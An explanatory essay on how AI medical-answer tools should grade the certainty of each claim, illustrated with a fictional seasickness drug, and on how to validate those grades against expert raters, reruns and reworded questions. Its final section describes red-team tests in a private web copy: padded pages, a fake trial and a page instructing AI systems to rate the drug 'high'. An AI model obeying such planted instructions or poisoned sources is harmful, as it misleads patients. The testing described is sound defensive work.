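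| | Prevents seasickness | Makes 2% of users drowsy | Safe with alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Four randomised trials | Nine health websites | None |
| Citation support | Yes, in all four | Yes, in all nine | Nothing to check |
| Independent origins | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Certainty | High | Very low | Cannot be judged |
| Reason | Large, consistent, blinded trials in ferry passengers | One case among 50 patients, with no comparison group | The search found no research on the combination |

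Any single grade for this answer would mislead the traveller. If the system graded the answer by its best evidence, the grade would be "high", and the traveller might have several drinks because of trials that didn't cover alcohol. If it used the lowest grade, as a guideline panel does with its critical outcomes, the traveller might leave behind a tablet that works. An average of "high" and "very low" would fit neither claim, and it would leave out the alcohol claim because the scale has no grade for an unknown. Counting sources would be even worse, since the drowsiness figure has nine and the benefit only four.

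The system can also use the record to decide what to do next. The four trials probably recorded side effects, so the system should check them for a better estimate of the risk of drowsiness. It should replace the claim about alcohol with a statement that it found no research on taking velorin with alcohol. Since velorin may cause drowsiness and alcohol certainly does, it could add that avoiding alcohol is the cautious choice. That addition would be advice, based on how little the traveller would lose by following it.

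A record this long would be tiresome to read beside every sentence. The answer could instead show "high", "very low" or "cannot be judged" next to each claim, with a brief reason and a link to the full record.

### Testing the grades

Developers should test the grades before asking doctors to rely on them, and someone outside the company should repeat the tests. iatroX competes with OpenEvidence, but its *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* sensibly suggests comparing the letter grades with the ratings of several GRADE-trained reviewers for each outcome, and including hard cases such as a rare side effect or a meta-analysis of weak trials.

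Testers need several experts because one expert's ratings contain so much error. In the standard model behind the Spearman-Brown formula, a perfect grader's ratings would correlate with an expert's at the square root of the expert's reliability. If that reliability is 0.5, the correlation would be only 0.71, so testers using a single expert could mistake an excellent system for a mediocre one. The average of five such experts has a reliability of 0.83, which raises the maximum correlation to 0.91. The experts should work independently and without seeing the system's grade. Testers should also calculate the score a system would get by giving every claim the most common grade.

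To find out whether claims with higher grades hold up more often, testers also need to know which claims held up. A programmer can check code right away by running it, and a lawyer can check a claim about a judgment by reading the judgment. For medical claims, testers could store each grade with its date and check later whether new trials changed the result.

Testers need more claims to distinguish grades that are closer together. If AI grades predicted whether claims would survive as well as Cochrane's grades did in the updates Djulbegovic and colleagues studied, testers would need about 30 claims at each grade to tell high from low, but about 270 to tell moderate from low. They should take only one claim from each answer, because claims that share sources tend to fail together. If the lower grades are indistinguishable, the developer should merge them.

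Testing stability requires two versions of the test. In the first, testers give the system the same claim and documents twenty times, so any change in the grade comes from the grader. In the second, the system searches again and writes a new answer each time, which is closer to what users experience. Trip Database (2025) acknowledges that AskTrip could give slightly different answers and cite different references for nearly identical questions. Small instabilities add up, so if each of five claims keeps its grade in 95% of reruns, independently of the others, all five keep their grades in only 77% of reruns.

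AskTrip now includes results from similar earlier questions among its sources. This should make its answers more consistent, but it could also repeat an early mistake, so testers shouldn't treat a stable grade as evidence that the grade is correct. They should also reword questions to check that the grade changes only when the meaning does. "Does velorin work?" and "Is velorin effective?" should get the same grade, while "Does velorin work in pregnancy?" should get a lower one if the trials excluded pregnant women.

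Finally, testers should try to fool the system. They can do this in a private copy of the web, so that invented research doesn't mislead real patients. For velorin, they might make the following changes one at a time.

| What the testers add | What the grade should do |
|---|---|
| Twenty more pages with the clinic's figure for drowsiness | Stay at very low |
| A sound trial of 800 people that measured drowsiness | Rise |
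| A retraction of the largest seasickness trial | Fall, if the remaining trials are too small or inconsistent |
| An impressive-looking trial of velorin with alcohol, whose registration number doesn't exist | Stay at "cannot be judged" |
| A page that instructs AI systems to rate velorin "high" | Stay the same for all three claims |

The test includes the sound trial and the retraction because a system could resist every planted page by ignoring all new information. Testers should also plant falsehoods in the question, since users often repeat things they have misread. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.62 on questions about treatment decisions, 0.60 when the question contained irrelevant details and 0.33 when it contained a false premise. There were only 17 questions of this type, and the model is now old, but the drop is large enough to justify testing current systems.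 A traveller who asks "Since velorin is safe with alcohol, how many drinks can I have?" should still learn that nobody has studied the combination.
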